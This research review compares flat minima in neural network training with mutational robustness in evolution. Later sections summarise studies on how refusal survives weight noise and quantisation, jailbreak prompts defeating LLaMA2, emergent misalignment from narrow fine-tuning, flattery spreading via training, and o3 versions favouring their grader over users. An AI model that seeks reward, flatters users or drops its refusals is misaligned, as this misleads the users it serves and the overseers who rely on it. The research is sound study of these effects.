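Evolution with frequent mutation also has a Bayesian counterpart, but in a different problem called filtering, where a learner tracks a hidden quantity that keeps moving, such as the position of an aircraft, from a series of noisy observations. Between observations, the learner spreads out its probabilities to allow for movement, as mutation spreads out a population. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) made this connection for discrete generations. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, proved a version for continuous time and continuous traits. They smoothed the stream of observations, used it to define a changing fitness landscape, and showed that the evolving population converges to the solution of the standard filtering equation as the smoothing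 becomes finer.

Under this correspondence, a learner who expected the correct weights to change randomly over time would favour broad peaks for the same reason that a mutating population does. Ordinary Bayesian learning assumes that the correct weights are fixed, so it has no counterpart to mutation.

Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins (2023), in *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure*, describe another exact match, with mutation, drift and recombination. Individuals die at rates that depend on their fitness. Each newborn draws the letter at every position independently from the whole population, with occasional mutations. In the long run, the probability of a particular population is

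(probability under breeding alone) × (product of all its members' fitnesses) / Z

which is the posterior of a known statistical model. Robustness can matter here, because the product includes the mutants' fitnesses and is larger if common mutants are fit. Poulton and colleagues report that genomes with error-correcting codes lose less fitness to mutation. But this posterior assigns probabilities to whole populations, whereas the posterior for a neural network assigns them to single settings of the weights. The breeding rule is also unrealistic, since every newborn can have as many parents as there are individuals. Poulton and colleagues chose it because it makes the model solvable.

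### The cost of curvature in a mutating population

To compare evolution with training, we can calculate how much growth a population loses on a curved peak. Take a single continuous trait x, and let the replication rate near the peak be f₀ − ½hx², where h is the curvature. Small Gaussian mutations add a variance of 2D per generation. The population's density ρ then follows

∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x² + (f₀ − ½hx² − f̄) ρ

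where f̄ is the average replication rate. The first term spreads the population out, and the second increases the density wherever replication is faster than average. Pathiraja and Wacker work with equations of this type and trace the continuous-trait version back to Kimura in 1965.

We can look for a steady state in the form of a bell curve with variance v. Its second derivative is (x²/v² − 1/v)ρ. For the density to stop changing, the terms in x² must cancel, so D/v² = h/2 and

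v = √(2D/h)

The remaining terms give f̄ = f₀ − D/v, which equals f₀ − √(D/2) √h. With several independent directions the losses add up:

growth rate = f₀ − √(D/2) × Σ √hᵢ

For example, if h = 4 and mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01, then 2D = 0.0001, and the formula gives v = 0.005 and a loss of growth of 0.01. We can check this against a generation-by-generation rule that *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) derives for bell-shaped populations. In one generation, selection shrinks the variance from v to v/(1 + hv), here from 0.0050 to 0.0049, and mutation adds back 0.0001.

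The square root arises because a steeper peak also keeps the population closer together. If the curvature is four times as high, the variance is half as large, so the loss of growth only doubles. This agrees with the earlier formula for a smooth peak, in which the loss was the mutation size divided by the peak's width, since that width is proportional to 1/√h.

### The cost in Bayesian learning and in SGD

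For the Bayesian posterior, the volume of a quadratic valley is inversely proportional to the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of the curvatures hᵢ. Taking minus the logarithm gives a penalty of ½ Σ ln hᵢ, plus terms that are the same for every valley of equal depth.

Label-noise SGD with a small learning rate has a penalty proportional to Σ hᵢ, as shown in the section on SGD. The penalty has no square root because a steeper valley also has more noise, so the weights are no closer together there.

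The evolutionary and Bayesian penalties also differ in how they act over time. For two one-dimensional peaks of equal height, with curvatures 1 and 4, the Bayesian odds in favour of the wider peak settle at 2 to 1. With mutations of standard deviation 0.01, a population on the wider peak grows faster by 0.005 per generation, so the odds in its favour rise about 150-fold every 1,000 generations.

If the narrow peak is now higher by 0.001, per data point for the Bayesian learner and per generation for the population, the two cases differ. The Bayesian learner favors the narrow peak after about 700 data points, since e^0.7 is about 2. The mutating population favors the wide one however long it evolves, because 0.001 is less than 0.005. In Bayesian learning with a fixed network, width gives an initial advantage that better fit can eventually overcome, whereas in survival of the flattest it increases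 the rate of growth.

### Three valleys in three different orders

Suppose three solutions are equally good and each has two directions of curvature. The table gives the quantity that each process penalises, so lower is better.

| Curvatures | Label-noise SGD: Σh | Mutating population: Σ√h | Bayesian posterior: ½ Σ ln h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 and 9 | 9.01 | 3.1 | −1.20 |
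| 0.01 and 25 | 25.01 | 5.1 | −0.69 |

Label-noise SGD favors the evenly curved valley (4, 4), then (0.01, 9), then (0.01, 25). The population favors (0.01, 9), then (4, 4), then (0.01, 25). The posterior also puts (0.01, 9) first, but it puts (4, 4) last, with (0.01, 25) eight times as probable as (4, 4).

The theories differ in how much low curvature in one direction can make up for high curvature in another. Halving a curvature lowers the Bayesian penalty by 0.35, whether the curvature is 0.01 or 25. It lowers the sum of curvatures by 0.005 in the first case and by 12.5 in the second. The square root lies between the two. "Flat" therefore means something different in each theory, even when we measure all three solutions in the same coordinates.

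The choice of coordinates can also change how mutation and SGD rank the valleys. If we measure the first weight in units 30 times as large, its curvatures rise 900-fold, to 3,600, 9 and 9. The Bayesian penalties all rise by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But if mutation and SGD act in the new units with the same settings as before, they now rank the valleys in the Bayesian order.

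The same formula can also have different causes. The rough calculation for Adam in the section on SGD produced a sum of square roots too, but the roots came from dividing each step by the typical size of its gradient. Adam trains a single network, so no selection against damaged offspring was involved.

### Peaks flatter than any quadratic

At a degenerate peak, fitness may fall as x⁴ or x⁶ instead of x². Let the replication rate be f₀ − x^(2k), where k = 1 is the ordinary quadratic case. A population of width r loses about D/r² to the spreading effect of mutation and about r^(2k) to lower fitness at its edges. These balance when r = D^(1/(2k+2)), which gives a loss of growth proportional to

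D^(k/(k+1))

The power is exact, because measuring x in units of this width removes D from the equation. The constants in front are 1, 1.06 and 1.14 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding loss has learning coefficient 1/(2k).

| Fall in fitness, or rise in loss | Growth lost when D = 0.000001 | Learning coefficient | Curvature at the bottom or top |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0010 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x⁴ | 0.00011 | 1/4 | 0 |
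| x⁶ | 0.00004 | 1/6 | 0 |

In a single direction, evolution and Bayesian learning both favor more degenerate minima. The exponent of D in the evolutionary result is exactly 1/(1 + 2λ), where λ is the learning coefficient from the Bayesian one. Label-noise SGD, as described by the sum of curvatures, treats x⁴ and x⁶ the same, because both have zero curvature at the minimum.

The agreement can fail when there are several directions. Let three weights each range from −1 to 1. Solution P has a loss of x² in one direction and is flat in the other two. Solution Q has a loss of x⁴ in all three. The learning coefficients add up to 1/2 for P and 3/4 for Q, so the posterior favors P by about 38 to 1 after a million data points. But with D = 0.000001, a population loses 0.0010 of its growth on P and only about 0.0003 on Q. One quadratic direction reduces growth more than three quartic ones because,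 when mutations are small, the stiffest kind of direction accounts for most of the lost growth. The learning coefficient therefore does not, in general, determine how well a peak withstands mutation.

### Can selection take gradient steps?

Several arguments claim a direct equivalence between natural selection and SGD. The simplest begins with a parent that leaves one exact copy and one mutant, of which only one survives. The mutation is a short step of length r, equally likely in every direction of a space with d dimensions. The mutant survives with probability ½ + c × (its fitness advantage), where c measures the strength of selection. Steps uphill survive slightly more often than steps downhill, and averaging over all directions gives

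average step = (c r²/d) × (slope of the fitness landscape)

So on average, selection moves the genome in the direction that increases fitness fastest, just as gradient descent moves parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The argument assumes a fixed fitness function, a continuous genome, and tiny mutations with no preferred direction. It extends to a larger population if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. It also holds when several mutations spread at once, as long as individuals exchange genetic material freely and the mutations don't affect one another's advantages.

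One could object that this result was almost inevitable, because mutation treats all directions alike and only the slope could give the average step a direction. A more serious objection is that SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples. If two weights have identical gradients on every example, SGD always moves them together, whereas random mutations move them independently. Two neurons with identical weights would therefore stay identical under SGD, as in the work on stochastic collapse, but mutation would immediately separate them. The average step may also not be proportional to the slope if a different rule determines which offspring survives.

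A changing environment could correlate the steps of evolution too, and optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps. These similarities reasonably support the comparison if it claims only that both processes climb. They don't support a shared preference for flatness, because in SGD that preference depends on the shape of the noise. Curvature also drops out of the average step in the selection model. A mutation and its exact opposite have the same second-order effect on fitness, so the contributions of that effect to the average step cancel.

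### The Gillespie-Orr equivalence

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Andrei Kucharavy and colleagues prove a more formal result for a class of search algorithms based on a model of adaptation by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. These algorithms test many random changes of limited size to a network's weights, each separately, and keep the best. For small steps on a smooth landscape, the best possible change points along the gradient. As the number of random changes goes to infinity, the selected change therefore converges to an SGD step on the same mini-batch.

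The theorem requires a nonzero gradient and a step size approaching zero. Curvature has no effect in that limit, and the gradient is zero at a minimum, so the theorem does not apply where flatness matters. The biological model also assumes that population size times mutation rate is below one, which rules out survival of the flattest. The theorem therefore cannot show that SGD has the same effect, although the paper compares flat minima with robust fitness peaks.

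The limit is also far from practice. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is about 1 in 10³¹. Kucharavy and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that a large network has many useful directions, since the steps SGD takes on different batches of four images are typically about 80 degrees apart. Their algorithm tested 20 random changes per step on a network with 9,854 weights and reached over 60% accuracy on MNIST digits after 800 steps, which shows that it can learn. But the best of 20 random directions in so many dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the gradient, so each step is almost entirely noise of equal strength in every direction.

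The researchers also tested what flatness does for a network trained with SGD. They compared three kinds of network:

- a wide network trained with dropout and batches of four images, which reached flat minima
- a wide network trained without dropout on batches of 128, which reached sharp minima
- a narrow network trained the same way, which also reached sharp minima

All the networks first learned eight of the ten digits, and then trained on all ten. The flatter networks already did better on the old digits, but they did no better on the new ones and did not learn them faster. They performed better when the researchers corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the input.

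This fits the suggestion that flat networks recognise each digit by several redundant features. But the flat networks had trained with some of their inputs randomly switched off, which directly prepared them for corrupted images, so flatness may not explain their advantage. Generalising in this test also meant handling unfamiliar digits, which is harder than recognising new images of familiar ones.

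### One lineage or the whole population?

Grimmer's derivation assumes less about the mutation rate and shows where a preference for robustness could enter. It divides an asexual population into small bell-shaped groups and follows one group's descendants. The average genotype of this lineage changes each generation by

σ² × (slope of log fitness) + random noise

where σ² is the variance within the group. The variance acts as a learning rate, because selection can only move a group that contains differences. The noise arises because the researcher keeps following a randomly chosen part of the group. Its variance must equal the variance that mutation adds minus any increase in σ². If the learning rate is constant, the noise is exactly as strong as mutation.

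Grimmer concludes that SGD with this added noise faithfully simulates evolution. That holds for a single lineage, but to recover the whole population, we have to run many lineages and weight each one by the product of its average fitnesses over all generations.

We can work out what this weighting changes. For small steps and constant noise of variance μ², an unweighted lineage spends time at each genotype in proportion to

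fitness^(2σ²/μ²)

This has the same form as the Sella-Hirsh distribution, so near a quadratic peak it penalises ½ Σ ln h. The weighted collection of lineages follows the equation for a mutating population, which penalises Σ √h. The landscape, the mutations and the individual steps are the same in both cases. Survival of the flattest appears only when lineages that lose less fitness to mutation are given more weight, and an ordinary training run has no such weighting.

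Plain SGD also lacks the added noise. Grimmer treats mini-batch randomness as a changing environment rather than as mutation or drift. With a constant learning rate and no added noise, the rule for the noise holds only if the mutation rate is zero, which again leaves selection without mutation.

Grimmer's approximation also requires the product of the learning rate and the curvature to be far below 1. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, that product is about 2 in the direction of highest curvature, so the approximation fails there even for a single lineage.

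## Does flatness protect a learned trait from random changes to the weights?

A flat minimum protects a network's average loss over its training data. A trait such as refusing harmful requests may contribute very little to that average, so the network can lose the trait while its loss barely changes.

Suppose one training example in 10,000 is a harmful request that the network should refuse. If weight noise destroyed every refusal and raised the loss on each of these examples by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005. In the earlier example of a network with a million weights, even noise that did little harm raised the loss by 0.1, 200 times as much.

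### A trait's own robustness

Let p(w) be the share of test prompts on which a network with weights w shows the trait. The trait's robustness is then how slowly

R(s) = average of p(w + ε)

falls as s grows, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight. One convenient summary is the noise level at which R drops to half its starting value.

A simple example shows why R can fall quickly at a flat minimum. Suppose a language model refuses a request whenever the first word of a refusal scores higher than the first word of a compliant answer. Let m be the refusal's lead and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the weights. Small noise changes the lead by about g·ε, which has mean zero and standard deviation s|g|. The model therefore still refuses with probability Φ(m/(s|g|)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

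With |g| = 100, two models with leads of 2 and 0.5 both refuse every time without noise. With noise of s = 0.01, the first refuses 98% of the time and the second only 69%, even though their training losses could have the same Hessian. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, but the slope of the lead may not be, so noise can affect a trait to first order while it affects the loss only to second order.

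### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusal in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They drew a random direction in weight space, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved each model along it by up to half that size. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases.

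All four models kept refusing throughout a region around their original weights, called the safety basin. Beyond its edge, refusal collapsed almost immediately. In contrast, scores on three subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were highest at the original weights and declined gradually away from them.

Keyword matching is a crude way to measure refusal. When Peng and colleagues tested a version of LLaMA2 that had not yet learned to refuse, it sometimes repeated its safety instructions, and the detector counted this as refusing. The detector would also count nonsense from a perturbed model as compliance, but the researchers report that the models still wrote fluently after refusal had collapsed.

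A basin's VISAGE score is the average share of requests that the perturbed models refuse. LLaMA2 scored 85 with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). The older Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74 with its usual system prompt and 21 without one. Mistral's weights and the curvature of its training loss were the same with and without the prompt, so that curvature cannot determine how well refusal holds up. Some of the gap may arise because Mistral refused fewer requests without the prompt even before any noise was added, since VISAGE depends on both the starting refusal rate and how it declines. The score also leaves out perturbed models that refuse nothing, so a basin where refusal dropped straight from 100% to zero would score 100 however narrow it was.

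Noise can even strengthen refusal. Four of six jailbreak prompts designed to get past LLaMA2's refusals worked on the original model, but some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted much better. In the simple model, a successful jailbreak prompt makes the lead m slightly negative, so noise either leaves the failure in place or restores the refusal. Six prompts are too few to measure the size of this effect.

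### Basins for other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. This conflicts with Peng and colleagues' view that only safety has this shape. The studies used different models and tests, and Chen and colleagues added noise of equal variance to every weight instead of scaling it by layer, so the disagreement may come from how the studies measured the basins.

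In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general knowledge basin. The same level of noise can therefore damage one trait and leave another intact in the same network. Both studies found wider basins in larger models.

Chen and colleagues couldn't test every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so they used a statistical bound. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that noise of standard deviation 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in over 90% of directions. Testing 44 random directions is enough for such a bound if all of them are harmless, because the chance of that would be below 1% if at most 90% of directions were harmless.

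The basins appeared when the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when they measured the probability of the correct answer. A trait can therefore be more robust than the loss inside the basin, because the model becomes less confident without changing its answer.

Thresholds also produce this pattern in the simple model, where a lead of four standard deviations almost never disappears. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds aren't the full explanation, because the wording of an answer often changes inside the basin while its conclusion stays correct. They suggest that SGD's tendency towards flat minima contributes. The changes in wording show that the language model can reach the same conclusion in several ways, but not that SGD's noise produced this redundancy.

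Training can also change a trait's robustness within one model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared four ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B (training it further on a smaller dataset). Its proposed method for restoring safety scored 56.1 on VISAGE, well above the other three.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means rounding its weights to a coarse grid so that they take up less memory. If the grid spacing is Δ, the errors lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and have a variance of about Δ²/12. If they behaved like independent noise, the trace formula would predict a rise in loss of about

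(Δ²/24) tr(H)

Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 makes the grid about 16 times as coarse, so the predicted rise is about 256 times as large.

Rounding errors are not random, however, because a given weight always rounds the same way. Standard methods choose the rounding that best preserves the model's outputs or internal signals on sample data. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this objective does not account for traits learned in safety training. It reports that quantised models can keep a low perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and still lose much of their safety behaviour. Its alternative objective pulls the quantised model towards the safety-trained original and away from the version before safety training. This preserved safety better at 4 bits without reducing general ability.

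The result is good evidence that a trait can change while loss stays about the same, since two roundings of one model can be similarly capable but differ in safety. It is weaker evidence about random changes to the weights, because the signals passing between layers were also rounded.

Other findings on quantisation are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that rounding after training affects safety inconsistently, while methods that continue training during quantisation tend to harm it. Continued training makes directed updates, so that harm is weak evidence about random damage. One study in the review found that heavy rounding made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but moderate rounding could make them more resistant. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can weaken or strengthen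 refusal. Some of the improvement could be because certain jailbreak prompts depend on a model's exact weights, as in the noise experiment on LLaMA2.

### Why is general misalignment more stable than narrow misalignment?

Flatness might also influence which trait a model learns. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes a model behave badly in many others. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examines why models learn the general trait when the narrow one would also fit the data.

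A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not confine the misalignment to medical questions. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the general misalignment well.

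Penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine worked. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the penalty was too weak, the rate of misaligned answers to the general questions could also be 0%, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. A model with a measured rate of 0% can therefore still have a trait that a change in the weights would bring out.

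The researchers trained a general and a narrow solution in each of three set-ups, all acting on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One set-up added a single vector to the layer's internal signals. The other two used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add the product of two small matrices to them, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. To test stability, they replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

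x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. In all three set-ups, the loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one. The general solution also reached a lower loss with smaller added weights, and when training continued without the penalty, narrow solutions turned into general ones.

This fits a preference for flat solutions, but two features of the test favour the general solution. First, the noise is proportional to the length of x if y has the same length as x, and the narrow solutions worked best at a greater length. With equal curvature, an adapter twice as long would receive noise twice as large, and its loss would rise about four times as much. Second, the narrow solution is a minimum of the medical loss plus the penalty, while the test measured only the medical loss. Narrow solutions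 change once the penalty is removed, which suggests that they were never at a minimum of the medical loss.

The test also measured the loss under noise rather than the rate of misaligned answers. It shows that the general solution still fits the bad medical advice when noise is added, but not how much noise would stop the model from misbehaving on other topics.

Flatness may not be needed to explain the outcome, because the general solution has the lower loss. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model must detect whether each question is medical, and even a rare mistake adds a lot to its loss. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. A narrow model that gives 99 of 100 answers a probability of 0.92, but misjudges one question and gives its answer 0.01, has a higher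 average loss of 0.129 despite doing better on the other 99.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning. None of the 29 schedules reported in the abstract led to less general misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions may not exist, or they may be too sharp for SGD to find.

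The trait is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

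### Do traits spread because they earn reward?

A trait could instead spread simply because it earns reward, regardless of flatness. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake.

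A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round in which a strategy succeeds adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its weight, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. Reward-seeking succeeds in every environment but starts 7 units behind a trick that works in only one. If all the training is in that environment, both gain 10 and the trick stays ahead. If training is split equally among 100 environments, each with its own trick, every trick gains 0.1 while reward-seeking still gains 10 and finishes 2.9 ahead. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

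A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones flatter the user, flattery rises from 50% to 52% of all answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule:

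change in trait = Cov(ω, z) + average of ωΔz

Here z is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. The second term covers changes in a given answer's score. It is zero for any trait we can read from the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

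Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right, and the equation closely tracked how much the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed.

This agreement isn't evidence for reward over flatness, because the Price equation is an identity and holds whatever causes the change in probabilities, including a drift towards flatter weights. A real test has to predict the change from reward alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer, with a formula that contains no measure of flatness. In it, a behaviour's gain per batch is proportional to its frequency times its average reward advantage, so a behaviour in 2% of answers with an advantage of 1 gains as much as one in 20% of answers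 with an advantage of 0.1. The report compares predicted with realised gains across 318 training runs, and finds that frequency and advantage together predict how behaviours change better than its earlier approach did.

Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is less consistent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught them that their grader rewarded something different from what their users wanted. Later versions acted more in line with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

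### What would tell the two accounts apart?

Experiments on emergent misalignment cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effect of success on the training objective, because the general solution is both flatter and more successful. The models were trained on example answers rather than rewards, so success meant a low loss instead of a high reward. A decisive experiment needs two traits, one more robust to random weight changes and the other with a higher reward.

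Suppose trait A earns slightly more reward but disappears under a little weight noise, while trait B earns slightly less but withstands it. Both start equally common in the model's answers. If only reward matters, A should win at every batch size and learning rate, as long as training runs long enough. If flatness matters, B should win when the training noise is strong enough, just as a slow replicator wins above the critical mutation rate. Researchers could also hold the noise constant and vary the number of environments in which each trait earns reward. If changing that number had a large effect, it would support the reward explanation.

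The batch size would need adjusting in this second part to keep gradient noise constant, because more varied environments also make the gradient noisier. Otherwise, if training favored the trait that helps in every environment, either the variety or the noise could be the cause.

A test on existing training runs would probably take less compute. Researchers could predict each trait's growth from its frequency and reward, then check whether traits that tolerate noise grew more than predicted. If flatness is responsible, the excess should be larger in runs with small batches. Traits that hardly affect the reward would suit this test poorly, because they also hardly affect its curvature, so a drift towards flatter weights should not protect them.

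## Do traits that resist random changes also resist further training?

Further training moves the weights in directions chosen to lower some objective. A trait can survive a lot of random noise and still disappear after a small update in one of these directions.

Take a network at a minimum with a million weights. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, so the trace of the Hessian is 10,000. A random step of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly over the million directions, so the average rise in loss is

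½ × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.005

A step of the same length along one of the steep directions raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 1² = 50, which is 10,000 times as much as the random step does. The random step does little harm because only 0.01% of its squared length falls in the steep directions. If training on a new objective produced a step of the same length with 1% of its squared length in those directions, the loss would rise by 0.5, which is 100 times as much as under random noise.

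### Flat directions leave room for change

A directed update can also remove a trait by moving the weights only along flat directions. This does not raise the old loss, but it can change behaviour that the old loss barely measures.

In the simple model of refusal from the previous section, suppose that a refusal leads a compliant answer by 2, and that the gradient of this lead has length 100 and lies entirely in flat directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a million weights moves the model by a length of about 10, and it still refuses 98% of the time. A directed update of length 0.02, which is 500 times shorter than the random move, removes the lead without changing the old loss.

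Making the old loss flatter would not help here. It would only add directions in which the model can change for free.

### Robust organisms under new selection

Something similar happens in evolution when the environment changes. The genotypes in a robust population can drift apart along a neutral genotype network, and some of these hidden differences may become useful when selection starts to favour a different phenotype. But robustness also makes each new mutation less likely to change the phenotype.

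Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when each effect outweighs the other. In their model, a fraction q of each genotype's mutations is neutral. Any other mutation produces one of the K phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of P possible alternatives. Each neutral mutation leads to a genotype that can reach a new set of K phenotypes. Selection then begins to favour one of the P alternatives.

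With K = 5 and P = 100, a given genotype has a 5% chance of being one mutation away from the favoured phenotype. A population with only one genotype would probably adapt slowly. If it had 50 different neutral genotypes, the chance that at least one of them was one mutation away would be 92%. But if q is near 1, almost no mutation changes the phenotype, and adaptation is slow again. In simulations with 10,000 individuals, populations adapted fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

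If K = P, every genotype can reach the favoured phenotype, so neutral diversity adds nothing and robustness only slows adaptation. Draghi and colleagues estimated K and P for simulated RNA molecules 40 letters long. A typical sequence could reach about 19 other shapes (K) out of more than 60,000 (P), so RNA meets the condition for robustness to help adaptation.

Unlike an evolving population, a single network in training has no store of variants. It can improve without them because the gradient at its current weights gives a direction of improvement. The two cases are alike only in that changes with no effect under the old conditions can matter under new ones.

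Experiments with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, support the idea that robustness can speed up adaptation. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) founded 12 lines from robust clones and 12 from less robust ones, all taken from the earlier populations that had evolved with rare or frequent co-infection. Every fifth generation for 50 generations, they heated the viruses to 45°C for five minutes, which stops about 80% of ordinary φ6 viruses from infecting cells. Both groups had similarly poor heat survival at the start, but the robust lines improved more (p = 0.016).

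The clones differed clearly in robustness across the larger set of 60, but among these 24 the difference, though in the expected direction, was not statistically significant. Each line also started from a single clone, so any useful variation had to build up during the experiment. Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014) later used whole populations in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, and the robust ones again gained more heat tolerance, and gained it faster.

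Zheng, Guo and Wagner tested a different mechanism in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability* (2020). They put a yellow fluorescent protein in bacteria through four rounds of mutation. In each round, they kept only the brightest 20% or so of cells in some populations, kept any cell that glowed above background in others, and applied no selection to the rest. They then selected all the populations for green fluorescence for another four rounds.

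The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow turned green fastest, although they held less genetic variation than those under weak selection and the two mutations that shift the colour to green were rarer in them when selection for green began. Their advantage was that they tolerated mutations better. When the researchers added random mutations, strongly selected populations produced 3.8 times as many bright green variants as weakly selected ones. Other mutations arise about 400 times as often as the two that change the colour, so a protein that gains one of those two will often also carry harmful mutations, which a protein that folds reliably can tolerate. *Protein stability promotes evolvability* had earlier reported a related result for cytochrome P450, the enzyme from the experiment on large and small populations. It found that mutants of a stabilised version were more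 likely to show new or improved functions.

The fluorescent proteins are the most informative case on persistence. The populations whose yellow colour best withstood random mutation also lost it fastest when selected for green.

But robustness doesn't always speed up change. Sanjuán, Moya and Cuevas, in *A genetic background with low mutational robustness is associated with increased adaptability*, found that less robust vesicular stomatitis viruses adapted better to a new host. Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022), in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, studied how the virus phage λ evolves to enter bacteria through a second receptor. Seven of eight variants with a heat-stable attachment protein evolved this ability significantly more slowly than the unstable variants. Most of the stable variants needed two mutations, one of which apparently loosened the protein, while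 the unstable ones needed only one. Strobel and colleagues did not directly compare robustness, so this is evidence about stability only.

Whether a robust population adapts faster than a fragile one can also depend on how long they have been evolving. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* compares a robust and a fragile Avida organism of similar fitness after moving both to an environment that rewarded four new tasks. At 0.3 mutations per genome, the fragile organism's descendants were ahead for about the first 500 units of Avida time, and the robust organism's descendants were ahead after that. At a tenth of that mutation rate, the robust line took about 6,500 units to get ahead. The researchers suggest that robust populations adapt more slowly at first because selection removes mildly harmful mutations less efficiently, and the harmful mutations that remain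 hold back beneficial ones. In an environment with 77 rewarded tasks, the results were mixed.

### Three kinds of persistence

A trait in a network may have to survive random noise, training on something unrelated, or training aimed at the trait itself. In the simple model of refusal, a small step of length r changes the lead by

r × |g| × cos θ

where g is the gradient of the lead and θ is the angle between the step and g. The table uses a million weights, |g| = 100 and a lead of 2. The cosine for unrelated training is an assumption, since it depends on the two tasks.

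| Change to the weights | Typical size of cos θ | Length needed to shift the lead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.001 | 20 |
| Unrelated training | 0.01 | 2 |
| Training aimed at the trait | 1 | 0.02 |

A trait that is flat, meaning that small weight changes barely affect it, survives small random changes almost by definition. There is good evidence that a flatter loss also helps a network keep its general abilities through unrelated training, but no good evidence that it reliably protects a narrow trait such as refusal. When training is aimed at removing the trait, the best methods so far have only delayed its removal.

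### Forgetting after unrelated training

Networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If learning a new task moves the weights a short distance from the old minimum, the loss on the old task rises by about half the squared distance times the curvature in the direction moved.

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this formula to argue that wider minima should reduce forgetting. They trained networks on two versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. "Stable" training used methods known to widen minima, such as dropout and a suitable learning rate and batch size, while "plastic" training did not.

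| Training on first task | Training on second task | Forgetting of first task |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

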